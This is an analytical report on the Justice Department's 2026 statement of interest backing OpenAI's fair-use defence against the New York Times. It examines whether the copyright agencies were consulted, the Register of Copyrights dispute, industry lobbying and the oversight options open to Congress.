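The government's Supreme Court briefs are better evidence, and they show that Eisgrau's recollection is incomplete. In *Google v. Oracle*, in 2020, the first Trump administration argued that Google's copying of Oracle's software code was not fair use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in 2022, the Biden administration supported a photographer against the foundation's fair use defence. Administrations of both parties had therefore taken firm positions on fair use within the previous seven years, each time for the copyright owner. Google won its case anyway, and the department now relies heavily on that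 ruling to defend OpenAI.

The government had changed sides by September 2026, at least on this kind of copying, but the change may have been less sudden than it looked. Jonathan Band, a copyright lawyer, told NOTUS that the administration had signalled it in executive orders and in a copyright case before the Supreme Court in 2025. Band also described the department's basic positions as "very mainstream" among legal scholars, though they were unusual for a department that had spent years arguing for the other side.

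## Whether the copyright agencies had to be consulted

The complaint about consultation rests on very little public evidence, mainly the September story by Fischer and Flynn reporting that the filing surprised the two agencies. The story does not reveal how many unnamed sources it relied on or whether any worked at either agency. The head of an agency could also have known about the filing even if most of the staff did not.

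The lawmakers are probably right that the department did not consult the offices, partly because of how it wrote about the Copyright Office in its statement. It also did not answer Axios, when it could easily have denied the account, but government departments ignore reporters for many reasons. Failing to consult the offices was unlawful only if a law required the department to do so.

### What the statutes require

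The statutes do not require the Justice Department to ask the two agencies for their input. Fischer's description of the agencies in the November story as "legally required to provide impartial input on copyright issues" could easily suggest otherwise.

Under 17 U.S.C. § 701(b), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, "shall perform" several functions, including advising Congress on copyright and providing "information and assistance to Federal departments and agencies and the Judiciary". The Register therefore has to help if a Justice Department lawyer asks about fair use, but nothing in the provision requires the lawyer to consult the Register.

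The Copyright Office describes the Register on its website as giving Congress "impartial expertise", but the word "impartial" does not appear in those two duties.

Under 35 U.S.C. § 2(b), the Patent and Trademark Office has a similar duty to advise the President, through the Secretary of Commerce, on intellectual property policy, and to advise federal departments and agencies. Here too, other departments are not required to seek this advice. Another part of § 2 preserves the Register's own copyright duties, so neither office has sole responsibility for copyright.

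Congress has made consulting the Register of Copyrights compulsory in other situations. Under 17 U.S.C. § 411(b), when someone in a lawsuit alleges that a copyright owner knowingly put false information in a registration, the court "shall request" the Register's advice on whether the office would have refused the registration had it known the truth. The Register's view can also be binding. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025), a Supreme Court filing about the Register's job, cites a rule that lets the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets certain royalty rates, refer a legal question to the Register and then requires the board to apply the answer. Neither § 701(b) nor § 517, the law that lets the department file statements of interest, places a similar requirement on the government's own lawyers.

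So the department probably had no legal duty to consult either office, and the lawmakers do not seem to claim otherwise. In the passages that Fischer reports, they ask for assurance that "the proper processes and procedures were followed" but do not name a law or rule that the department might have broken, which makes their complaint harder to assess.

### Custom

A government department can break a custom, a practice that officials expect each other to follow, without breaking the law. Breaking a custom has no legal penalty, but it can be a good reason for Congress to ask questions.

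Some evidence suggests that consultation is customary in Supreme Court cases. The government's copyright briefs there have often named lawyers from both the Copyright Office and the Justice Department, as in the 2022 Warhol case. The OpenAI statement names only Justice Department lawyers, but the comparison is imperfect because the Solicitor General's consultation rules don't cover trial courts.

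The lawmakers can fairly say that the department usually works with the Copyright Office on important copyright briefs. It would be harder for them to show that it does so on statements of interest, because those are too rare in trial-court copyright cases to show much of a pattern.

The custom matters because statements of interest, according to Fischer, are supposed to give the position of the whole US government. A judge who reads that "the United States" holds a view on fair use might reasonably assume that the government's copyright specialists share it, or at least had a chance to object. The department disclosed the Copyright Office's disagreement in a footnote, but the statement does not mention the Patent and Trademark Office's view, so Judge Stein cannot tell from it whether that office agrees.

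### What the Copyright Office would probably have said

The Copyright Office had already published its opinion on training generative AI in a 107-page report released on 9 May 2025. The report was the third part of a series that had earlier covered digital replicas of people and whether AI-made work can be copyrighted. *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI Copyrightability*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, quotes the report at length.

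The office expected some training to be fair use and some not to be. It thought the case for fair use was strongest for models used for research or analysis, because their outputs are unlikely to replace the works used in training. In its view, companies go beyond the established boundaries of fair use when they make commercial use of "vast troves" of copyrighted works to produce material that competes with those works, especially if they got them illegally. For uses in between, the answer would depend on which works a developer used, where they came from, what the model was for and what controls the developer had put on its outputs.

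The office also considered whether a court should judge training by itself. It agreed that identifying the specific act of copying is important, but wrote that training alone "is rarely the ultimate purpose" and that fair use must also be judged in the context of the overall use. This is nearly the opposite of the department's position, which depends on considering training and outputs separately.

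On the fourth fair use factor, the office saw three ways AI could harm the market for a work. The owner could lose sales, lose licensing fees, or face market dilution, in which a model produces so much competing material that it hurts authors even when no output resembles their text. The office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but thought the danger was serious because AI systems can produce so much so quickly.

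The office thought voluntary licensing deals could work in some areas but might be hard to extend to all the text that developers need. It opposed a compulsory licence, which would let developers use works for a set fee without the owners' consent, because adopting one too early could stifle the market for voluntary deals. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the office suggested that collective licensing might fill the remaining gaps. The firm adds that the office thought copying from pirate sources to make competing content was unlikely to be fair use, particularly where a licence was reasonably available.

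If the department had asked for comments on its draft, the Copyright Office would probably have objected to the central claim that training on copyrighted text is in itself fair use. It would have wanted Stein to decide based on the evidence about these particular models. It might also have asked the department not to set aside the question of how OpenAI acquired the articles.

Consulting the office might well have produced a brief that supported neither the Times nor OpenAI. Some of the office's reasoning helps OpenAI, because news articles are more factual than novels and the office gave developers credit for controls on outputs, which OpenAI says it has. Other parts help the publishers, since OpenAI sells a commercial product that may compete with newspapers, and some publishers already license their work to AI companies.

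The office released the report as a "pre-publication version", which is unusual, and said that a final version would follow in the near future with no substantive changes expected. More than a year later, Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* still described formal publication as something that could happen. The draft label matters less than it seems to, because even a final report would not bind a court, and the early version is a good guide to the office's views if it expected no substantive changes.

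### Footnote 17

The Justice Department cites the report only in footnote 17 of its statement. The footnote supports the department's criticism of *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 ruling in which a California judge took market dilution seriously. The department writes that the judge cited no case for the theory, and that the Register "appeared to endorse a similar theory in a report".

It gives two reasons to disregard the Register. First, her interpretation "does not warrant deference", for which it cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how much weight judges owe to an agency's reading of the law. Second, her "threadbare reasoning" ignored all the case law on use-by-use analysis and on which market effects count.

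The point about deference is reasonable, but it does not answer much. The Copyright Office had itself written that weighing the four factors was up to the courts. A court can also find an argument persuasive without owing it deference, and the department presumably hopes Stein will treat its own statement that way.

The charge that the Register ignored the case law looks overstated. The office considered whether to assess training separately and came to a different conclusion. The footnote reproduces a passage from *Campbell*, a leading Supreme Court decision, that the report had quoted on market harm. The department concedes that this passage can be relevant, but argues that any competition must come from the specific use in question and involve outputs similar enough to replace the original. A narrower and better criticism would have been that the office gave too little support for dilution,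 a theory it admitted was untested.

The footnote also cites only two of the report's 107 pages, both about harm to the market. The department does not respond to the office's concerns about pirate sources or to its distinction between research and commercial models. It also does not mention that the report is a pre-publication version, which would have been an easy way to play down the report.

The footnote mentions that the Register "is currently challenging her removal". This has no bearing on whether her reading of copyright law is correct, and mainly reminds the judge that the administration wants her removed. The footnote reads like a reply to an opponent, which is modest evidence for the lawmakers' claim, because a copyright lawyer shown the draft would probably have objected to the word "threadbare". But the department could have heard the objection and kept the word.

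### The dispute over the Register

By September 2026, the department and the Register were opponents in a case before a different court. Their dispute began in May 2025. On May 8, Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, who had appointed Perlmutter in 2020. Perlmutter released the AI report the next day. The day after that, a White House official emailed Perlmutter to say that her job was over, effective immediately.

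Trump then named Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General at the time, as acting Librarian. Blanche, to whom the lawmakers addressed their letter, tried to replace Perlmutter as head of the Copyright Office by appointing Paul Perkins, another Justice Department official, as acting Register. Perlmutter did not accept this and kept working.

Perlmutter alleges that Trump fired her because he disagreed with the report, and the timing fits. But Trump had removed Hayden the day before the report came out, so he may have been replacing the Library's leadership anyway. Both explanations could be true if the White House knew what the report was going to conclude.

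Perlmutter sued on 22 May 2025. Both sides accept that a lawfully appointed Librarian can fire the Register, so the main legal question is whether Blanche was ever the acting Librarian. Trump relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president temporarily fill certain vacant posts in an "Executive agency". Perlmutter argues that the Library of Congress belongs to the legislative branch, so the Act does not apply. The Department of Justice answers that the Register does executive work, such as issuing regulations, ruling on applications to register copyrights and meeting foreign governments. It also argues that if Trump could not appoint an acting Librarian, the Constitution allowed him to fire the Register directly.

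The courts have so far ruled only on whether Perlmutter can keep the job while the case continues:

- Between May and August 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal trial court in Washington refused three requests to protect Perlmutter's position. Kelly found no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling could not put right.
- On 10 September 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by two votes to one. It ordered Blanche, Perkins and others not to interfere with Perlmutter's work as Register during the appeal. Judge Florence Pan compared the firing to a president "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Judge Justin Walker dissented, reasoning that the Register exercises executive power.
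- In October 2025, the department asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The justices put off a decision until they had ruled on two other firings, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court.
- On 29 June 2026, they held that a president can fire members of agency boards despite laws that protect them, but that members of the Federal Reserve's board must get at least some process first. A day later they left Perlmutter in office in a two-sentence order. It was "not a ruling on the merits", as Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reported.

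The case then returned to the appeals court, where Perlmutter filed a brief on 31 August 2026 (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The Justice Department filed the OpenAI statement the next day, probably by coincidence, since each case had its own timetable. The administration has continued to argue that it can remove Perlmutter during the appeal (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The written arguments were due to finish on 30 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*. The appeal appears to be undecided, so Perlmutter remains the Register for now.

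### How the dispute complicates consultation

To consult the Copyright Office in the usual way, the department would have had to ask Perlmutter for help while arguing in court that she had no right to hold her position. It would have been asking about the subject of the report that, by her account, got her fired. Its lawyers would also have had to be careful, because professional rules restrict lawyers from directly contacting a represented opponent about the matter in dispute. The same people may have been involved in both cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a Stanley Edmund Woodward Jr. among the lawyers who appeared for the defendants in her case in May 2025, presumably the Woodward whose name is on the statement.

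These are real difficulties, but the department could have worked around them. The Copyright Office has its own legal staff, and a Justice Department lawyer could have sent them a draft with a note saying the request conceded nothing about Perlmutter's status.

The dispute also cannot explain why the department left out the Patent and Trademark Office, if it did. The President chooses that office's director, and nobody there was suing Blanche. An administration that distrusted Perlmutter could have turned to that office as an obvious alternative for copyright advice, but apparently did not. This part of the complaint most needs an explanation, though it gets much less attention than the failure to consult the Copyright Office.

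Each side's position on consultation is also in some tension with its position in the Perlmutter case. The department argued in its Supreme Court application that the Register's job is not purely legislative, because the Register advises federal departments and the courts as well as Congress. The department relied on that duty to argue for control of the office, so it would look inconsistent if it now treated the office's advice as unimportant.

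Many of Perlmutter's supporters have the opposite problem, because they argue that the Register is a legislative officer. Two senior House Democrats, Joseph Morelle and Jamie Raskin, made that argument in an amicus brief in September 2026, according to *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, the advocacy group that represented them. If they are right, it is harder to insist that the Justice Department clear its arguments with the Register, because one branch of government does not normally need another's approval for what it says in court. But asking for advice is a much smaller step, and § 701(b) makes that advice available whichever branch the Register belongs to.

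### The case for each side

The lawmakers' best argument is that consultation would have taken the department almost no effort. Congress pays for a staff of copyright specialists and requires their chief to help any department that asks. The department was about to take a position on one of the largest copyright questions in decades, and it could have sent both offices a draft without having to accept any of their comments.

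If the department had consulted the Copyright Office in August 2026, it could also have learned whether court rulings had changed the office's views since its May 2025 report. The two California rulings that the department discusses most, *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, came out in June 2025. Both judges called training highly transformative, though they disagreed about market dilution. The department relied on much of their reasoning but criticised the Register for a report written before either decision.

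The department can reply that it already knew what the Copyright Office thought. The office's report was public, and the department cited it and told Stein that it disagreed. The White House had also stated in its March 2026 framework that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, so the department can argue that consulting the Register would not have changed the administration's position. Congress gave the Attorney General the power to speak for the United States in court. If the department had to wait for every interested agency to agree, it might miss the deadline or file something too vague to be useful.

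This is a good answer to any claim that the department acted unlawfully, and a fair one to the complaint about the Copyright Office. It does not answer the complaint about the Patent and Trademark Office, because the department cites no public document giving that office's view. The lawmakers would make more progress by asking whether anyone at the Commerce Department saw a draft and, if not, who decided not to send one.

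## How the administration reached its position and who asked for it

The Trump administration published a document stating its view that AI training is lawful more than five months before the Justice Department argued the point to Judge Stein. As the lawmakers point out, the administration also said in that document that it supported letting the courts decide. Several technology companies and groups had already asked the government for help with the copyright cases, and one venture capital firm had requested almost exactly what the department later filed.

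### From AI leadership to fair use

The earliest Trump administration document the department cites for its interest in the case is the executive order of 23 January 2025. In the order, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", but did not address copyright. The order also called for an action plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should include. The office received 8,755 comments, according to Mintz (2025). The government had not yet published them, but some commenters had released their own, including several requests about copyright.

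The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, did not address fair use, an omission Georgetown Law called a "surprising snub" to the AI industry. At the launch, however, Trump took the industry's side. According to Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025), he said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for "every single article, book or anything else that you've read or studied". His remarks had no legal force and concerned whether paying was practical, not what the Copyright Act requires. But they show that he sympathised with the industry more than a year before the department filed. Two industry groups cited the remarks heavily in submissions to the White House that autumn.

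In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling two White House advisers to prepare recommendations for Congress, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The following March, they produced the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It appears to be the first formal policy document in which the administration wrote that AI training does not violate copyright law. Trump signed another order on AI innovation and security on 2 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes that order in its statement only for general aims such as "encouraging AI innovation" and deploying secure technology quickly.

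Sag considers the department's warnings about competition and national security consistent with the administration's earlier position, going back to the January 2025 order and the Action Plan. That is true of its general policy of removing obstacles for American AI companies, but the administration had said much less about copyright itself, with some remarks in July 2025 and one sentence in March 2026. The White House gave no legal reasons for its view in the framework, so the department's 20-page statement may be the first full public explanation of it.

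### The charge of reversal

In one sentence of the framework, the White House wrote that the administration "believes" that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but acknowledged arguments to the contrary and therefore supported "allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". The department quotes the beginning of that sentence, and the lawmakers cite the end.

The department left out the White House's word "believes", its acknowledgement of contrary arguments and its support for letting the courts decide. It also inserted "in and of itself" between two quoted phrases. In the statement, an opinion that the White House knew others disputed reads like a plain fact about the law. Lawyers often quote only the helpful part of a document, and the department gave a citation, so Stein could look up the rest. Still, a judge deciding the question might want to know that the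 White House thought there were serious arguments on the other side.

Even in full, the sentence is weak evidence of a reversal. The administration thought training was lawful in March and still thought so in September. It could also leave the question to a court and argue one side of it there, just as the groups that sent Stein amicus briefs in October all tried to persuade him without opposing letting him decide. The framework is a list of recommendations to Congress, so the sentence most naturally means that judges should settle the question without new legislation.

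The framework's next sentence helps the lawmakers more, though Fischer does not report that they cited it. The White House wrote that Congress should "similarly" avoid any action that would "impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question. The word "similarly" suggests that the administration was also describing its own restraint. If so, the department later abandoned that restraint by filing a statement of interest, which is meant to influence how a judge resolves a question.

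The department can answer that a new law could take the decision away from the courts, while a brief only gives them an argument to consider. That is a good answer, and the word "similarly" alone is weak evidence that the administration promised to stay silent. But someone who read the framework in March could reasonably have expected the administration to stay out of the lawsuits.

The framework and the statement are also in some tension over what Congress should do. The department tells Stein that a "wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" is a matter for elected representatives. An author who wants protection from market dilution would therefore have to ask Congress, but the White House has told Congress not to interfere while the courts consider fair use. The White House also asked Congress to watch the court cases and consider whether creators need more protection, which leaves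 some room for later action.

The publishers' complaint that the framework encouraged licensing is less persuasive, partly because a company can buy a licence even if it believes it doesn't need one. The White House suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but added that such legislation should not address when a licence is required. The department mentions both points in its statement.

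The administration therefore kept its view on training but began arguing for it in a particular lawsuit. Neither the framework nor the passages quoted from the June order explain why. The reason may be the court's schedule, because the parties were about to file their summary judgment motions and the department had an obvious opportunity to influence the ruling. Someone outside the government may also have suggested that the department file.

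### What the technology industry requested

OpenAI made its request in March 2025, in response to the consultation on the action plan. Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, argued that training is fair use because models learn patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public (Lehane, 2025). He warned that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

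Lehane then made four requests about copyright. The last was for the government to monitor "ongoing litigation" and policy debates, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". The Times had been suing OpenAI for more than a year by then, so the company surely had that case in mind. But Lehane did not name it or say which department should weigh in or how.

A notice on the submission's first page lets the government reuse its contents "without attribution" in the action plan and associated documents. This was standard wording for the consultation and did not apply to court filings, though it might look suspicious to anyone who thinks the department copied a company's arguments.

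Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, made a much more specific request in its submission to the same consultation. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, the firm said the department should submit statements of interest in the AI copyright suits already under way, arguing that training is fair use. The firm's public summary of its submission, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), is vaguer. It urges the administration to "clarify" that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models, but does not mention court filings.

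The Chamber of Progress made its request in October 2025, during a second White House consultation. The timing was probably deliberate, because Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) reports that the group wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's lead science adviser, and put AI companies' potential liability at up to $1.5 trillion. The group wanted Trump to order the Justice and Commerce Departments to file amicus briefs or intervene in the copyright cases. If that failed, it wanted the White House to draft legislation limiting damages.

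This request was unusual even among the groups that responded. *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use* (Whitford, 2025) reported that groups on both sides of the fair use dispute wanted to leave it to the courts, while at least one organisation wanted the administration to play a more active role. The White House's March framework followed the majority, at least in its wording.

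Copyright owners were lobbying too. In March 2025, more than 400 actors, musicians and other entertainment figures, including Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, signed an open letter against weakening copyright for AI training. The News/Media Alliance, the trade group for news and magazine publishers, submitted its *Response to the Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) to the October consultation. Vitale (2025), who runs CreativeFuture, a coalition of creative companies and workers, also responded, objecting that AI companies and their investors wanted the government to declare training fair use through "an Executive Order, an agency report, or other statement". The White House therefore had both sides' views well before the department filed, although it is unclear whether the department's lawyers read any of these submissions.

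### How closely the filing matched the requests

The table compares the main requests with what the department did.

| Request | Who made it | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in AI copyright cases | Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress; OpenAI in general terms | Filed in the OpenAI litigation |
| Use a statement of interest | Andreessen Horowitz | Used one |
| Argue that training is transformative | Andreessen Horowitz | Made this one of its two main arguments |
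| Argue that training uses no more data than necessary | Andreessen Horowitz | Argued that what matters more is how much of a work reaches the public |
| Argue that training poses no risk to the market for the original work | Andreessen Horowitz | Argued that training causes no market harm of the kind that counts under copyright law |
| Oppose large class actions | Chamber of Progress | Did not discuss them |
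| Argue against very large statutory damages | Chamber of Progress | Warned of "massive liability" in a footnote, but did not challenge statutory damages as such |
| Involve the Commerce Department | Chamber of Progress | Filed alone |

Andreessen Horowitz's request is by far the closest match to the filing. Over 17 months earlier, the firm had called for the same department to file the same kind of document with the same conclusion. The Chamber of Progress was more concerned with the size of possible damages, which the department hardly discussed. It also wanted the Commerce Department involved, but the filing reportedly surprised that department's Patent and Trademark Office. The administration therefore did not follow much of the Chamber's plan.

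The match with Andreessen Horowitz's request could still be a coincidence. A statement of interest is the obvious way for the government to support one side in a private lawsuit. Any lawyer defending AI training would argue that it is transformative and does not harm the market, because purpose and market effect are the two fair use factors that matter most.

The language is also slightly similar. Andreessen Horowitz complained about "legacy media companies", and the department warned that licensing fees would benefit "legacy media outlets", though "legacy media" is a common phrase. The firm also argued that heavy regulation makes it harder for small companies to compete with large ones, and the department similarly fears that licensing costs would give the largest companies an "oligopoly".

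The department could also have found many of its arguments in public court files. Five days before it filed, the digital rights group EFF and Chamber of Progress argued in another AI copyright case that copyright is meant to prevent infringement, not creative competition (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026). The department told Stein much the same thing, so similar arguments are weak evidence of private contact.

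### Who funds the Chamber of Progress

The Chamber of Progress describes itself as a centre-left group, but large technology companies provide much of its support. Dayen lists its corporate partners as Andreessen Horowitz, Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple and Uber. Meta and Twitter were partners when it launched. Complete Music Update also names Suno, an AI music company. The group reported revenue of $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023, the latest years for which Dayen found public tax returns.

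Neither list includes OpenAI or Microsoft, the two defendants in the Times's case. But Google, Meta and Midjourney faced their own copyright suits, so they would benefit if other judges adopted the department's argument. Andreessen Horowitz is also on the list, so the two most specific requests for intervention came from connected organisations and should not count as independent.

According to the group's National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". Dayen is sceptical, noting that the group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used to lobby for Google and that leaked emails showed the group coordinating with the company. The group did not respond to Dayen's request for comment. Both accounts could be accurate, because staff can know what funders want even if the funders have no vote.

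### Access, money and a possible government stake

Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported in February that the firm was regularly the first outsider top White House officials called when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Current and former aides said the officials called Collin McCune, the firm's chief Washington lobbyist, who also co-wrote its public recommendations with two others. This is good evidence that the firm had plenty of opportunity to press its case at the White House. It doesn't show that McCune discussed the OpenAI case with anyone there, or that the firm had similar access to the Justice Department.

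Technology companies have also spent heavily to gain Trump's favour. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* puts the industry's spending on Trump and Republicans at $653 million or more and names OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies seeking favour. Dayen adds that at least seven of the Chamber of Progress's partners donated to Trump's White House ballroom. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence. Even if its total is right, these companies wanted many things from the government, including lighter regulation, and nobody has publicly tied any of the money to the statement.

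The government may also have had a financial reason to help OpenAI. In July 2026, less than two months before the filing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of the government acquiring a 5% stake in the company, according to NOTUS. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told NOTUS that companies might want government investment because they expect a government shareholder to favour them. NOTUS did not report a completed deal. If officials were negotiating one while the department prepared its statement, Congress would have good reason to ask whether the same people worked on both.

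Brandon Butler of Re:Create disagreed that a government stake in OpenAI would create a conflict. He argued that a government wanting to make OpenAI the permanent winner might choose not to support fair use, since expensive licences would keep smaller rivals out. But OpenAI has fought the Times for almost three years and could owe a great deal of money if it loses, so it clearly thinks it would be better off winning. A government with shares in the company would presumably want it to win too.

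The department does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied any contact with companies about the statement. Woodward publicly explained the filing on policy grounds, writing on X that the administration would not let foreign adversaries gain an advantage because of a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law". That may well have been the real reason, but Woodward did not say who had suggested the filing.

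Lobbying disclosures probably wouldn't settle the matter either. Lobbyists' reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act name the agencies they contacted and the issues they raised, but not the officials they met or the dates. The Act also exempts responses to public consultations like these two, and some contacts with an agency about a court case it is responsible for. A company's lawyer might have discussed the OpenAI case with the department without anyone having to report it.

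### Lobbying, legal help and improper influence

The evidence clearly shows that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress openly lobbied the government to take their side, in response to public invitations. Such lobbying is legal and routine, and copyright owners did it too. The requests plausibly had some effect, though the president had expressed a similar view and may have needed little persuading. Andreessen Horowitz may have influenced the decision to go to court more than the administration's view of training AI on copyrighted work.

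There is less evidence that companies supplied the department with legal analysis. Their submissions contained short legal arguments, but these went to the White House, and no public evidence shows that a company gave the department a memo or draft text. The department openly cites OpenAI slides in the court record for the company's claim that it has taken steps to prevent its models from reproducing substantial parts of works. It also cites an OpenAI web page about a mathematical discovery. The department could have obtained both sources without private contact with OpenAI.

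A company would not necessarily be wrong to send the department a legal memo. Outside groups have long asked the department for statements of interest, and its lawyers can check the law. The main problem would be that Stein did not know about the memo. A judge may take the government's opinion more seriously because it seems independent of the parties, and would want to know if one of them had helped write it.

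The spending, the access and the possible stake justify questions but not an accusation, because they show only that companies had the means to influence the filing and that the government might have had a motive. Improper influence would require more, such as an official trading the filing for a donation or working on it despite a personal financial interest in the outcome. The public record contains no evidence of either.

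### The Live Nation settlement

Fischer and Flynn cite the Justice Department's March 2026 settlement with Live Nation and Ticketmaster as an example of a few officials making a major decision, reportedly without telling the career lawyers on the case. The Biden administration had sued to break up the two companies, and Fischer and Flynn say the lawsuit had support from both parties.

The example makes it more believable that senior officials would keep the OpenAI statement to themselves. In both accounts, a small group at the Justice Department acted quickly, without the relevant experts, on a matter of great value to large companies. The two events were less than six months apart.

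The Live Nation case is weak evidence about the OpenAI statement in other respects. The government was the plaintiff in Live Nation and gave up part of what it had sued for, while in the OpenAI case it only offered an opinion. The department's own lawyers were left out of the Live Nation decision, while officials at other agencies were left out of the OpenAI one. It is not clear that the same officials made both decisions, or that anyone excluded career copyright lawyers from the OpenAI filing. Secrecy also doesn't prove outside influence, because officials may hide a decision to avoid leaks or an internal argument.

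Fischer and Flynn also mention that in March 2026 the department and the Federal Communications Commission approved a merger between the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna in what the reporters called an unusually synchronised way. Both agencies had to review that merger, so they had more reason to coordinate, but the department evidently can work with another agency on a media matter when it wants to.

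The two cases also differ in how much the public can learn about the companies' contacts with the government. When the department settles a civil antitrust case through a court order, the Tunney Act requires the company to tell the court about its communications with federal officials concerning the deal, except for talks between its lawyers in the case and the department. No similar rule applies to a statement of interest, so OpenAI and Microsoft did not have to disclose any contacts they may have had about this one.

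## What Congress can do to get answers

The House Democrats who wrote to Blanche had no power to compel an answer. Their party's committee chairs will have that power when it takes control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but getting internal documents from an unwilling department could still take years. A freedom-of-information request may be a quicker way to get messages that companies sent the department.

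### Why the department can ignore the letter

Congress can compel people to hand over documents, but the power belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies. They delegate it to their committees, which issue subpoenas after a majority vote or, in many committees, on the chair's signature alone. Individual members can't issue subpoenas, however many of them sign a letter, and neither can the minority party.

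The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2017), which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that individual members of Congress have no authority to conduct oversight, so agencies could choose whether to answer their letters. This infuriated Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority* (Rapallo, 2026), he held up the nomination of the office's new head until the White House promised to use its "best efforts" to answer members of both parties.

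The Office of Legal Counsel then softened its position in *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019), which advised departments to give members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration". But they may still refuse a request that is too burdensome, seeks privileged material or would delay answers to committees. The Justice Department could plainly object that a request for every draft of a court filing seeks privileged material. The office also quoted an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's oversight manual, which says that individual members are entitled only to "voluntary cooperation".

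The office accepts that a committee's request, unlike one from individual members, gives both branches a constitutional duty to look for a compromise, even before anyone issues a subpoena. Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House Oversight Committee, thinks the office exaggerates the difference, because a chair's letter isn't enforceable without a subpoena either. Any committee member can propose a subpoena and ask for a vote. Summer Lee, a Democrat in the minority, won such a vote for the department's files on Jeffrey Epstein despite the chair's opposition. Balint and Ross could try the same in the Judiciary Committee this year, but they would need Republican votes.

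The department has recently ignored similar letters. In August 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that Blanche had missed their deadline to answer a letter about department lawyers misleading judges.

### The seven-member rule

Under 5 U.S.C. § 2954, an executive agency "shall submit any information requested of it" by seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of the equivalent Senate committee, if the request relates to a matter within their committee's jurisdiction. The members making the request can all belong to the minority party.

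The draft of Pingree's letter had seven signatures, but the law requires seven members of the Oversight Committee, and only two of the signers, Khanna and Krishnamoorthi, sat on it. The letter would reach seven only if all five members who apparently joined later were also on the committee. The lawmakers do not invoke the law in the passages that Fischer reports.

In 2023, and again in 2025, House Republicans adopted an order requiring the committee's chair to be one of the seven members making a request, according to Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule*. The order doesn't change the statute, so an agency arguably still has to comply with a request the chair hasn't signed. But members who ignore the order break House rules and could face discipline.

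It is also unclear whether the seven could enforce their request. Two trial courts held that only Congress as an institution can sue. A federal appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court took the case. A new administration then handed over nearly all the records, and the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's decision without ruling on who was right. The executive branch also reads the law more narrowly than its wording suggests, because Congress passed it in 1928 while eliminating routine reports that nobody read.

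From January the rule will matter less to Democrats, since a committee chair from their own party can simply issue a subpoena.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will have about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to an Associated Press estimate in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). They also took seven Senate seats from Republicans, which gives them at least 54 of 100. They still won't be able to override a Trump veto without many Republican votes, but they won't need his signature to issue subpoenas.

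Republicans keep the committee chairs until the new Congress meets in early January. After that, four bodies could take up the matter:

- The House Judiciary Committee covers both the Justice Department and copyright. Raskin is the obvious choice to chair it.
- The House Oversight Committee can investigate almost any part of the government. Its senior Democrat is Robert Garcia of California.
- The Senate Judiciary Committee has similar responsibilities to its House counterpart. Dick Durbin, its senior Democrat, did not run again, and it is unclear who will succeed him as the party's leader there.
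- The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations will probably have Richard Blumenthal as its chair, according to Justice Connection (2026), in *Oversight Is Not a Crime*.

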